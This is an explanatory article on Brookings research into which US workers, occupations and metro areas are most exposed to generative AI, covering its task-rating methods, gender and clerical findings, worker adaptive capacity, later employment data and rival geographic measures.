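# Brookings research by Sifan Liu and colleagues on the US metro areas and workers most exposed to generative AI

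## Who did the research and how exposure was measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, economists began estimating which jobs generative AI could change most. They commonly break each job into tasks and judge whether AI could speed up each one. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, published two such estimates for the United States: a national report on workers in October 2024 and a shorter brief on counties and metro areas in February 2025. A metro area is a city plus the surrounding counties linked to it by commuting. Estimated exposure was highest in well-paid office work and in the cities where that work is concentrated, roughly the reverse of what Brookings researchers had found for earlier automation.

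Exposure here means the extent to which generative AI could speed up or perform a job's tasks. A high figure does not mean the job will disappear. An accountant may get more work done in a day, or the firm may need fewer accountants, and the exposure figure is the same in both cases.

The findings on workers come from the October 2024 report *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, by Molly Kinder, Xavier de Souza Briggs, Mark Muro and Sifan Liu. Brookings describes Liu as a former senior research analyst in its metropolitan policy program, whose subjects there included small businesses in the pandemic and the effects of digitalization on labor markets. The metro figures come from a February 2025 brief that builds on the report, *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*. New Geography's article about the brief, *The Geography of Generative AI*, credits it to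 Muro, Shriya Methkupally and Kinder, but not Liu. An earlier study by Muro and Liu, *The geography of AI* (2021), mapped where universities and companies develop AI, rather than whose work it affects.

### Rating the tasks

Brookings took its task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, the research group OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. The version they used lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons." It also lists 2,087 broader work activities, many of which recur across occupations.

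The raters judged whether a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Based on this judgment, the raters put each task in one of three classes.

| Class | Test | Examples from the instructions to raters | Counts as |
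|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed (E0) | No halving of the time, or the quality drops | Work that needs hands, walking or precise measurement; anything the law reserves for a person | 0 |
| Exposed to the model alone (E1) | ChatGPT by itself at least halves the time | Translating; answering emails; summarizing a medium-length document | 1 |
| Exposed with added software (E2) | The model alone falls short, but software built on it could halve the time | Searching an organization's files; summarizing more than 2,000 words; looking up current facts online | 0.5 |

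Raters separately marked tasks that depend on images, and Eloundou and colleagues then included those in the added-software class. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could easily understand it and because they wanted a high threshold, since they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

Both people and GPT-4 applied the test. The authors labeled the activities that plainly need physical effort, and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models labeled the remaining activities and some of the tasks. Separately, an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated every task together with its occupation. The human and GPT-4 labels for individual tasks matched about 66% of the time. When the authors gave GPT-4 a slightly different prompt, its answers matched its earlier ones 76% of the time.

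Some of the disagreement arose because the human contractors mostly saw a general activity without the occupation attached. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over money at a window and an online merchant sending email confirmations, and a single label cannot be right for both. They also didn't come from a wide range of occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done. The two sets of ratings agree much better when averaged over whole occupations.

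### From tasks to an occupation score

The occupation score adds up the task ratings, with tasks that need added software at half weight:

occupation score = share of tasks in E1 + 0.5 × share of tasks in E2

If the model alone could halve the time on 6 of an occupation's 20 equally weighted tasks, and added software could do so on another 8, the occupation's midrange score is (6 + 4)/20, or 50%, because tasks that need added software get half credit. Eloundou and colleagues also report a low version, which ignores added software (6/20, or 30%), and a high version, which gives it full credit (14/20, or 70%). Kinder and colleagues used the midrange version, which they describe as assuming a moderate amount of future innovation in the software around the model.

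O*NET labels some tasks core and others supplemental, and for most of their results Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. If 12 of the 20 tasks are core, including all 6 in the first exposed class and 6 of the 8 that need software, the score rises from 50% to 59%. Several of the paper's results use equal weights instead, and Eloundou and colleagues report that the choice does not meaningfully change the patterns they find. Neither weighting measures how much time workers spend on each task.

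The results depend much more on the half weight for added software. By the human ratings, only 3% of US workers are in occupations with more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone. The share is 49% with full credit for added software, and 19% with the midrange score. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs*, in the journal *Science*, shows a similarly wide gap, from 1.8% of jobs to just over 46%. Most of the exposure in these figures therefore comes from software that had not yet been built when the raters did their work.

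Kinder and colleagues give a midrange figure of more than 30% of workers, which is higher than 19%. The most likely reason is the choice of rater. Their comparison of women and men uses GPT-4's ratings, whereas Eloundou and colleagues treat the human ratings as primary. For occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree, which employ about 72 million people, the average score was 0.47 from the human raters and 0.51 from GPT-4. The difference is small, but the two scores fall on either side of the cutoff for counting workers.

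### Two different 50 percents

The 50% line for occupations is easy to confuse with the 50% time threshold for tasks, and the Brookings report doesn't clearly separate them. A task meets the time threshold if AI can at least halve the time it takes, while an occupation reaches the line if its score is at least 50%. The headline finding, that more than 30% of workers could see at least half of their occupation's tasks disrupted, depends on both. Elsewhere Kinder and colleagues write of occupations in which generative AI "could save 50% of the time on tasks", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that AI will soon halve the working day.

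Suppose every task in the 20-task occupation takes equally long and AI exactly halves the time on each exposed one. The model alone then saves 15% of the working day, or 35% if somebody builds all the added software, but the occupation's score is 50% in both cases.

"Half of the tasks" is a loose reading of a 50% score, because very different jobs can get that score. An occupation with 20 tasks scores 50% if the model alone can speed up 10 of them and nothing helps with the rest, or if the model can speed up all 20 but only with added software.

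### Tasks that need no human oversight

Kinder and colleagues also wanted to gauge whether a worker would still be needed, which time savings alone don't show. They used a separate set of OpenAI estimates of how likely GPT-4 was to complete a task without human oversight. They labeled tasks with both high exposure and a high likelihood of this "more likely to automate", then added up the tasks by occupation as before.

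This is the less reliable of the two measures. The methods appendix gives no cut-off for "high". The report also lists writing and responding to emails, reading text from PDFs and searching an organization's documents as things GPT-4 can do autonomously. That list closely follows the 2023 instructions to raters, which gave these as examples of tasks a model could speed up, in some cases only with extra software or image tools. Even if a model halves the time a paralegal spends searching files, the paralegal may still have to check what it found.

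### Known limits, and who paid

Kinder and colleagues describe their figures as "directionally useful" and list several limits. The ratings reflect GPT-4's capabilities and don't project those of later models. They often overstate the effect on jobs because they leave out obstacles to using AI at work, such as legal risk, privacy and customers who prefer to deal with a person. They also can't account for new kinds of work, though earlier technologies created many, such as the mechanics' jobs that came with mass-produced cars.

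The task method can also understate risk. It compares a person working with AI to the same person working without it, so it misses cases where the customer stops needing the tasks at all. A fashion model has low exposure, since AI cannot apply makeup, wear costumes or pose as directed. But a retailer can generate pictures of a model who doesn't exist and skip the photo shoot, which puts the job in danger even though none of the model's tasks has become faster.

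OpenAI supplied the data, and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, advised the Brookings team. Omidyar Network, Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA funded the work. The last three sell AI or the chips that run it, so they have some interest in how large its reach appears. Nothing in the report suggests that the funders shaped the numbers. Eloundou and colleagues published their instructions to raters, so anyone can repeat the ratings to check the results.

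### What happens when others rate the tasks again

Several groups have done so, partly because the original is out of date. Its instructions described models like those in ChatGPT in early 2023, before GPT-4 was available there. Under those instructions, searching the internet or summarizing a long document required added software. Chatbots in 2026 can do both without it, and can carry out long sequences of steps in a browser or an office program, so some tasks that counted half in 2023 should now count in full.

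Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, rewrote the classes for current systems and had newer models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks. When the models also had to consult news reports and research abstracts on what AI can do, along with facts about each workplace, exposure was generally lower than in 2023. The labels were also more stable, with fewer than 1.6% changing when a setting that controls randomness was raised, compared with more than 20% without the evidence. The new scores are closer to how people use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, but this is limited support because people may be slow to take up a tool that would help them.

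The same three researchers questioned the half weight for added software in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), which combines seven models. Their main index, adjusted to fit Claude usage, counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 ratings if added software gets half credit, but more if it gets none. They think no data can settle which weight is right, because the question is how much credit to give today for software that does not exist yet.

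A harder problem for the Brookings percentages is that models given the same instructions produce different exposure ratings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three recent models rate identical tasks and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, with agreement as low as 57%. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, a later IZA World of Labor article by one of the three researchers, reports that the share of occupations with "high direct exposure" ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on whether GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 or Claude 4.5 did the rating. A figure like "more than 30% of workers" is based on one model's ratings, and another model's could have produced a very different figure.

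Asking people who know the work is slower but avoids some of these problems. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), evaluators with relevant job experience graded what models produced on 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks, most of which take a person between one and ten hours. GPT-4 still selected the tasks, keeping only those where it predicted a time saving of at least 10%, so evaluators never saw work that it wrongly ruled out.

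Other measures of exposure do not rely mainly on task ratings. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven approaches, including ones based on patent filings, on the abilities a job requires and on records of what people ask AI models to do. Brookings has also moved toward usage records. In *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026), Muro, Todd Jones and Methkupally replaced OpenAI's ratings with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which gives twice as much weight to uses where Claude does the task as to uses where it helps a person do it. Anthropic's measure still depends partly on the 2023 ratings, because it gives a zero to any task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as not exposed, no matter how often people now use Claude for it.

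## Which workers are most exposed

Kinder and colleagues found that 85% of American workers are in occupations where generative AI could speed up at least a tenth of the tasks. A little over 30% are in occupations where it could speed up at least half, which leaves roughly 55% in between. The figures apply to whole occupations, so a bookkeeper who spends the day on the phone with clients counts the same as one who spends it on invoices.

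Exposure was highest in computing, business and finance, engineering, law, and office support. It was lowest in manual work and fairly low in poorly paid service jobs. Teaching, health care and social services were in the middle. AI could save elementary school teachers and registered nurses substantial time on about a third of their tasks. For teachers, these include grading, planning activities and preparing reports. Nurses could get help with patient records, test results and changes to treatment plans, but would still have to examine patients and put in IVs. Because far more Americans work in health care than in law, moderate exposure in health care can affect more people than high exposure in law.

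Exposure generally rises with an occupation's pay and education level, though Brookings noted a dip at the very top. The dip may be because the best-paid occupations include surgeons and other doctors, who work partly with their hands.

Educated workers tend to be the most exposed, but the millions of clerks in office support are a big exception. Their jobs pay modestly and many don't require a degree, yet they are among the most exposed. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, used the same 2023 task ratings and found an average score of 52.5% for administrative support, the highest of any major group in their study. Professional and managerial occupations averaged 40%, because that group includes nurses and teachers as well as programmers and financial analysts.

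### Women and clerical work

By GPT-4's ratings, 36% of women work in occupations with exposure scores of at least 50%, compared with 25% of men. Brookings had found men more exposed to earlier kinds of automation. The gap comes entirely from which jobs men and women hold, since a male and a female paralegal get the same score. Muro told CBS News (*AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds*) that the finding concerns "what women do in the economy rather than what they are." Women hold a disproportionate share of both the office jobs that require a degree and the clerical jobs that don't. Men do most of the construction, trucking and factory work, where exposure is low.

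Like the Brookings research, *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations. It built on work by the Pew Research Center and Anthropic, and also found differences by race, education and income. Kinder and colleagues report that White workers hold a disproportionate share of some highly exposed jobs, while bank tellers and HR assistants roughly match the racial makeup of the labor force.

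Kinder and colleagues worry most about office and administrative support, which employs nearly 19 million people, the overwhelming majority of them women. It is one of five occupational groups that combine relatively high exposure with high potential for automation. The automation measure is rough, as explained above, but it fits the history of these jobs, since technology has been reducing clerical employment for decades. Jobs such as bookkeeper, legal secretary, bank teller and payroll clerk have given women without a college degree most of their chances at stable, decently paid work with some prospect of promotion. A woman who loses one of these jobs may have to take less secure, lower-paid work.

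A high score may also mean different things for a clerk and a lawyer. The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou explains why in a commentary on an earlier draft of Manning and Aguirre's paper (Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*). If AI speeds up a few of a worker's tasks, the worker can spend the time saved on the others, get more done, and may end up in greater demand. If AI takes over nearly all of the tasks, demand for the worker falls steeply, as it did for telephone operators when automatic switching arrived. An average score doesn't distinguish between these cases. A clerk who mostly processes forms has less other work to turn to than a lawyer who also appears in court, although the Brookings researchers didn't measure this directly.

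Clerical workers also have little say in how their employers use AI. Union membership in most of the highly exposed industries is below the national average of 10%, and in finance unions represent about 1% of workers. Hollywood writers, by contrast, won contractual limits on AI in 2023 by going on strike.

### Who could cope with losing the job

Losing a job costs some people far more than others, and exposure scores contain no information about that. Brookings tried to add it in January 2026. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, combined the 2023 exposure ratings with an estimate of adaptive capacity, meaning how well the workers in an occupation could cope if they lost their jobs. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization; their co-authors were Muro and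 Methkupally of Brookings. The underlying paper by Manning and Aguirre covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of the US workforce, and builds the estimate from four things:

- **Savings:** the median worker's liquid wealth after unsecured debt, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations.
- **Local job density:** how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where people in the occupation work.
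- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

For skills, a match with a large or growing occupation counts for more than a match with a small or shrinking one:

transferability = Σ (employment × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) ÷ Σ (employment × (1 + projected growth))

The sums cover the occupations a worker might move to, and the growth rates are official projections for 2024 to 2034. Manning and Aguirre put the four components on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the results. A score of 75 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers.

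The most exposed quarter of the workforce, 37.1 million people, works in occupations with exposure scores of about 46% or more. Of these workers, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter, and 4.5 million are in between. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, about 18.6 million would be above the median and 9.3 million in the bottom quarter, so highly exposed workers tend to have more adaptive capacity than average. The correlation between the two measures is 0.50.

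| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks, general | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
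| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

Secretaries and marketing managers have almost the same exposure, but secretaries are at the low end of the scale for adaptive capacity and marketing managers are at the high end. About 86% of the 6.1 million workers with high exposure and low adaptive capacity are women (some 5.2 million). Three occupations (office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries) account for about 5 million of the total. Almost a million receptionists are about as exposed as secretaries but are left out because they score a few points above the cutoff for low adaptive capacity. Raising that cutoff from 25 to just above 30 would increase the total to about 7.4 million, so the 6.1 million is best treated as a rough estimate.

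According to CBS News, the researchers said that roughly 70% of workers in exposed roles could probably move to a job with comparable earnings. The index can't show that, because it ranks occupations against each other, and half of all workers will be above the median however bad the job market gets.

Of the four components, liquid wealth has the strongest correlation with exposure (0.59), followed by local job density (0.43) and transferable skills (0.23). Highly exposed occupations have slightly older workforces, which counts against them. Such savings let people pay the bills while they look for a suitable job, but the research that Manning and Aguirre review offers only limited evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. The evidence on education is also mixed. One study they cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for high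 school dropouts, while another found smaller losses among the better educated.

Papanikolaou has related doubts about the index, which leaves out housing wealth even though many households keep most of their savings in their home. Equal weights are convenient, he says, but weights based on evidence of what helps displaced workers would be better. He also cites research he co-wrote on new technologies and individual earnings between 1980 and 2010, which found that even when a technology raised demand for an occupation, people already in it often lost income while newcomers gained. The losses were largest for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers in the same occupation and industry, perhaps because their skills were hard to use elsewhere. A well-paid 55-year-old financial analyst may therefore be less secure than a score of 99 suggests.

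Manning and Aguirre acknowledge other limits. The index gives every worker in an occupation the same score, though two office clerks can have very different savings and job markets. The wealth figures come from a household survey with as few as 15 respondents in some occupations. Most importantly, the index relies on studies of people who lost jobs while other work stayed fairly stable. If AI reduces demand for many kinds of office work at once, a secretary whose skills suit payroll or insurance claims will find those jobs shrinking too. The formula above would still count those jobs as options, except to the extent that official projections already show them declining.

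Smaller places, particularly in the Mountain West and Midwest, have the largest share of employment in highly exposed jobs with low adaptive capacity. Many of these places are college towns, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, or state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada. Universities and state governments employ a lot of clerks. The share is below the national average of 3.9% in San Jose (2.9%), Seattle (3.1%) and San Francisco (3.4%). The differences are modest, though. The share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 metro areas and smaller urban areas, and nine in ten areas fall between 3.1% and 5.2%. Big cities still have the largest number of these workers.

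### What has happened to employment so far

By late 2026, there was enough employment data to see whether exposed workers were losing ground. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), an October analysis for the Pew Research Center, compares average employment in 2017–19 with the average from January 2023 to June 2026. It scores 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 on Pew's own scale of how far generative AI could perform or assist with their important tasks. Construction laborers score 0.70, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09, according to a local news account, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026).

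In Pew's model, employment grew by 9.3% in occupations at the top of the exposure scale and fell by about 2.6% in those at the bottom. Men accounted for nearly all of the growth at the top, where their employment rose 17.8%, compared with 0.5% for women. The table gives the change in employment associated with each extra point of exposure. One point is roughly the difference in exposure between a construction laborer and a bank teller.

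| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |
| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, including two-year degrees | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

Men and women without degrees mostly do different work. Adkins (2026) explains in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that the men are more likely to drive trucks, build houses or move freight, so the gains in highly exposed jobs went to a relatively small share of them. The women are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists or customer service representatives.

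These results don't fit easily with the idea that AI will affect educated workers most. Graduates have high exposure, and exposure seems to predict AI use. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between the two across occupations. But Pew found no significant link between exposure and employment among graduates of either sex. The decline was among women without a bachelor's degree, many of whom do the clerical jobs that worried Kinder and colleagues in 2024.

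That is an association, and AI may not be the cause. The comparison starts in 2017–19, so it includes the pandemic and several years of change before ChatGPT existed, and clerical work was declining well before that. Employers may also have started to prefer graduates for office jobs, which would reduce the number of women without degrees in those jobs even if the jobs survived. But that alone wouldn't explain why men without degrees gained.

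Payroll records offer a partial check on Pew's result and fit it only loosely. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, produced with the payroll company ADP, uses the same 2023 ratings as Brookings and tracks employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment has fallen by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and 2.5% for men of that age. In the least exposed fifth, it has grown by 1.3% a year for women and 2.7% for men. Young women therefore trail young men by 2 percentage points a year in the most exposed fifth and 1.4 points in the least exposed, so they are doing worse almost regardless of exposure. The link between AI exposure and the gender gap again comes mostly from the mix of jobs, as 65% of the young women are in the two most exposed fifths, compared with about half of the young men. The dashboard covers a narrower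 age group than Pew and only firms that use ADP, so both results could be right.

The same records show a much clearer divide by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young software developers, most of whom probably have degrees, are among the groups with large declines, but they are so few that Pew's average for all graduates could easily hide their decline.

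Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. It shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. In a June 2026 analysis, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed most of the worsening for young workers since 2023 to a general fall in job openings, with AI a secondary factor (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*).

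Young workers are falling behind mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. If AI is even partly responsible, the adaptive capacity index misses an important group, since it estimates only how well people would cope after losing a job they already had. The index also gives an occupation a higher score for having fewer workers over 55, because older people find it harder to recover from losing a job.

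## Which metro areas are most exposed

Each occupation has the same exposure score nationwide, so one city can be more exposed than another only if a larger share of its workers are in high-scoring occupations. Brookings' February 2025 brief, *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ*, estimates these differences across US counties and metro areas.

The researchers matched OpenAI's ratings, which covered 858 occupations, to 738 occupations in federal employment statistics. Some of the federal categories combine several rated occupations, and for those the researchers used the average rating. They then multiplied each occupation's score by the number of people who do that work locally, and added up the results. As a share of local jobs, the calculation is:

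local exposure = Σ (occupation score × local jobs in that occupation) ÷ all local jobs

If a town has 1,000 jobs, 300 in occupations that score 60% and 700 in occupations that score 20%, its exposure is (180 + 140)/1,000, or 32%.

A metro area's exposure figure reflects its mix of jobs, not whether its workers use AI. An accountant in San Jose counts the same as one in Toledo, even if only the first uses a chatbot. The figure for Las Vegas would not change if every hotel in the city bought AI software, but it would rise if a bank moved its back office there.

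### The most and least exposed places

San Jose has the highest exposure of the metros for which figures are available, at 43%. Brookings also lists San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington as highly exposed, and Las Vegas, Toledo and Fort Wayne as much less exposed. Several figures in the table come from McIntyre's summary of the brief on the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., *This City Is Where AI Will Get The Most People Fired*. The headline is misleading because exposure is not a forecast of layoffs.

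| Area | Exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 43% | Brookings |
| Boulder | 41% | McIntyre |
| Washington, San Francisco | 39% | McIntyre |
| Seattle, Austin, Durham, Trenton, Ann Arbor | 38% | McIntyre |
| All metropolitan areas | 35% | Brookings |
| Las Vegas | 31% | Brookings |
| All nonmetropolitan areas | 30% | Brookings |

McIntyre gives San Jose 42% rather than 43%, probably because of rounding. The metro area consists of Santa Clara County, at 42.8%, and the much smaller San Benito County.

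Most of the highly exposed metro areas have one or more of a large technology industry, a national or state government, and a big university. Population matters less. Las Vegas has more than two million people, but its exposure is only a point above the nonmetropolitan average because so many residents work in hotels, restaurants and casinos. Milwaukee is among the most exposed parts of Wisconsin but only about average nationally, according to the education news site Work Shift.

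Exposure varies more among counties than among metro areas. In California, it ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County to 26.7% in Mono County, a thinly populated part of the Sierra Nevada that depends on tourism. It is around 40% or more in King County, which includes Seattle, and New York County (Manhattan). In North Dakota and Mississippi, which have no big centers of office work, exposure is fairly low in every county and varies little between them.

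Exposure varies less across most of the country than between these extremes. Santa Clara County is 16 points above Mono County, but the gap between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas is only five points. Most metro areas have a much lower concentration of programmers than San Jose, and every rural county has bookkeepers, school secretaries and bank tellers. A person's exposure therefore depends much more on their occupation than on where they live, so a secretary in Mono County is far more exposed than a construction worker in San Jose.

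### An average or a head count?

Brookings describes San Jose's 43% as the proportion of local workers for whom generative AI could change at least half of what they do. That would be the share of workers whose occupations score at least 50%. But the method note describes an average of scores, as in the formula above, and mentions no cutoff. Elsewhere, the brief calls the same figures the "share of AI-exposed jobs", a third description that doesn't specify how exposed a job has to be.

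The difference can reverse a ranking, as two imaginary metros show.

| Metro | Workers' occupation scores | Average score | Share of workers at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half at 60%, half at 20% | 40% | 50% |
| B | All at 45% | 45% | 0% |

Metro B has higher average exposure but, by a head count, no exposed workers. Real places also differ in this way, though less sharply. A tech center may have many programmers and many cleaners, while a town built around a hospital and a school district has many workers with mid-range exposure scores. The method note is the more specific description, so the safest reading of "43%" is that the average San Jose worker is in an occupation with a score of 43%.

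In a November 2026 brief, Washington State's Employment Security Department counted an occupation as exposed if AI could save significant time on at least half of its tasks, according to The Seattle Focal's *State report* (2026). By that cutoff, 30% of jobs in Seattle-King County are in exposed occupations, well below Brookings' figure for the same county. The cutoff may not explain the whole difference, because the department had no rating for 11% of the state's jobs and may have used different ratings from Brookings' for the rest.

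The state's figures also vary more from place to place. North central and south-central Washington are both at 13%, less than half the Seattle figure. An average narrows the differences between places because it includes the moderate exposure of nurses and teachers, who work everywhere. Counting only workers above a cutoff leaves them out and includes mainly office and computer workers. Had Brookings used a cutoff, the gap between urban and rural areas might well have been wider than five points.

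### Two newer measures

In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metro areas using job postings. It started with ratings of how much generative AI could change the way people perform almost 2,900 workplace skills. For each sector, such as software development or caregiving, it calculated the share of skills that AI could largely transform, with or without a person still involved. It then averaged those shares for each metro, weighting each sector by its share of local postings over the 12 months to May 2026. A score of 59 means that AI could largely transform 59% of the skills in a typical local posting.

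San Jose scored highest at 59, followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The average was 44, and the lowest scores were about 40, in Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. Most metros therefore score within a few points of the lowest, while a few tech and government centers score well above them. The top ten also includes two places that few people would call tech hubs: Lexington Park, Maryland, which has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville, Alabama, a center of aerospace research.

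A metro area's score on Indeed reflects the jobs employers advertise, which can differ from the jobs people hold. If Seattle's software companies stopped hiring, the city's score would fall even if all their programmers kept their jobs. Jobs with high turnover also count for more than their share of employment because employers advertise them more often.

The second measure is Brookings' own, from a June 2026 county study by Muro and colleagues. They again weighted occupation scores by local employment, but took the scores from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Those scores count automation double, so an occupation where people have Claude write whole reports can score much higher than one where they use it just as often to help revise drafts. The extra weight on automation makes sense for a study of anxiety about jobs, but the scores would be a poor guide to where AI makes workers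 more productive.

The scores are much lower than in 2025 because people have so far used Claude for only part of the work it could do. Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C., area score between 13% and 17%. Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada score between 10% and 11%, with Nevada the lowest of all the states. Arizona and Georgia are among the 15 most exposed states, probably because Phoenix and Atlanta account for so much of their employment.

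Muro and colleagues report that 14% to 19% of workers in the 100 most exposed counties are in occupations where people already use AI more to automate work than to augment it. Like the San Jose figure, this range is a weighted average of occupation scores, which doesn't give the share of workers in any particular kind of occupation.

The study is mainly about voting. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 have three-quarters of the group's population. That proportion is high, since most US counties voted Republican that year. The researchers attribute it to where people with particular jobs and skills live, and they don't suggest that AI changed anyone's vote. Arizona and Georgia, which both voted Republican, are exceptions to the pattern. The researchers think worry about AI and jobs could become a political issue first in places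 such as Manhattan, Boulder and Seattle.

San Jose and its county rank at or near the top on all three measures, and Seattle and San Francisco also rank high on all three. The measures agree less about other metro areas. Boulder has the second-highest figure in the press summary of the 2025 results but is not in Indeed's top ten, nor are Durham, Trenton or Ann Arbor.

The agreement on the top metro areas is still useful because Indeed rated skills rather than tasks and looked at vacancies, so the position of the big tech centers doesn't depend on OpenAI's ratings or on one set of employment statistics. But all three measures base a place's exposure only on its mix of jobs. Any method that gives programmers a high score will put San Jose near the top, whether or not people there use AI more than others or have begun to lose work to it. Even the June 2026 study has its records of real AI use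 by occupation, not by county.

### Where people use AI

Testing the map requires local data on something other than jobs. In May 2026, Microsoft researchers Misra, Wang and colleagues provided some in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, which estimates the share of working-age people in each county who actively use AI. Their data come mostly from desktop and laptop computers and cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Many counties have too few users for a reliable figure, so a statistical model fills the gaps using data from neighboring counties and the rest of the state, along with the age of the county's population and how urban it is.

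AI use is broadly higher in the more exposed metros. Among the 35 largest, it is highest in Washington, at almost 40%, and lowest in Pittsburgh, at just over 25%, according to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026). Misra and colleagues also found higher use in counties with more professional services, information and finance jobs, and lower use in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. These differences held after they adjusted for age, income and how urban the county was, which supports estimating exposure from an area's job mix more strongly than another exposure score could.

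The match between exposure and actual use is far from perfect, though. Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta also have high use, and the five states with the highest use are Maryland, Utah, Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, none of which Muro and colleagues named among the most exposed. Students explain part of the mismatch. Of the 15 counties with the highest use, 13 are in the top 5% for their share of residents aged 18 to 24. In Williamsburg, Virginia, a college town, nearly three-quarters of residents use AI, and much of that use is presumably for homework.

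The urban-rural gap is also much larger in use than in exposure. About 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties use AI, compared with 16.2% in rural ones, so rural use is about half of urban use. Rural exposure in the Brookings data is about six-sevenths of urban exposure, and a difference in jobs that small can't easily explain a twofold difference in use. Part of the gap in use may come from the Microsoft data, which could miss people who mainly use phones or Apple computers despite the researchers' adjustments. The figures also include AI use outside work.

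### Jobs in the most exposed metros

The closest thing to a direct test of whether exposed places are losing jobs comes from California. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) combine AI exposure scores with state records of new unemployment insurance claims. Statewide, they found no surge in claims from highly exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. But in the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from those occupations rose sharply and stayed high. Claims also rose among college-educated workers in exposed occupations and were particularly high in technology sectors.

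The Bay Area result is consistent with AI eliminating jobs in the places at the top of Brookings' list, but exposure alone can't explain it, because an office clerk in Fresno has the same score as one in San Francisco, and the state as a whole shows no rise. Either Bay Area employers have gone further in replacing work with AI, or the technology industry has had problems unrelated to AI. Tech companies hired heavily during the pandemic and began cutting back in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The claims data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

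Seattle has a similar problem. Clarridge (2026), in *Tech job postings plunge 44% in the Seattle area as competition surges*, cites state figures showing that employment in King County's information sector, which includes much of the software industry, has fallen by 12.4% since late 2022. The drop is large, but it covers one industry rather than exposed workers in general. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that job postings are somewhat lower overall in highly exposed metros but does not attribute this to AI.

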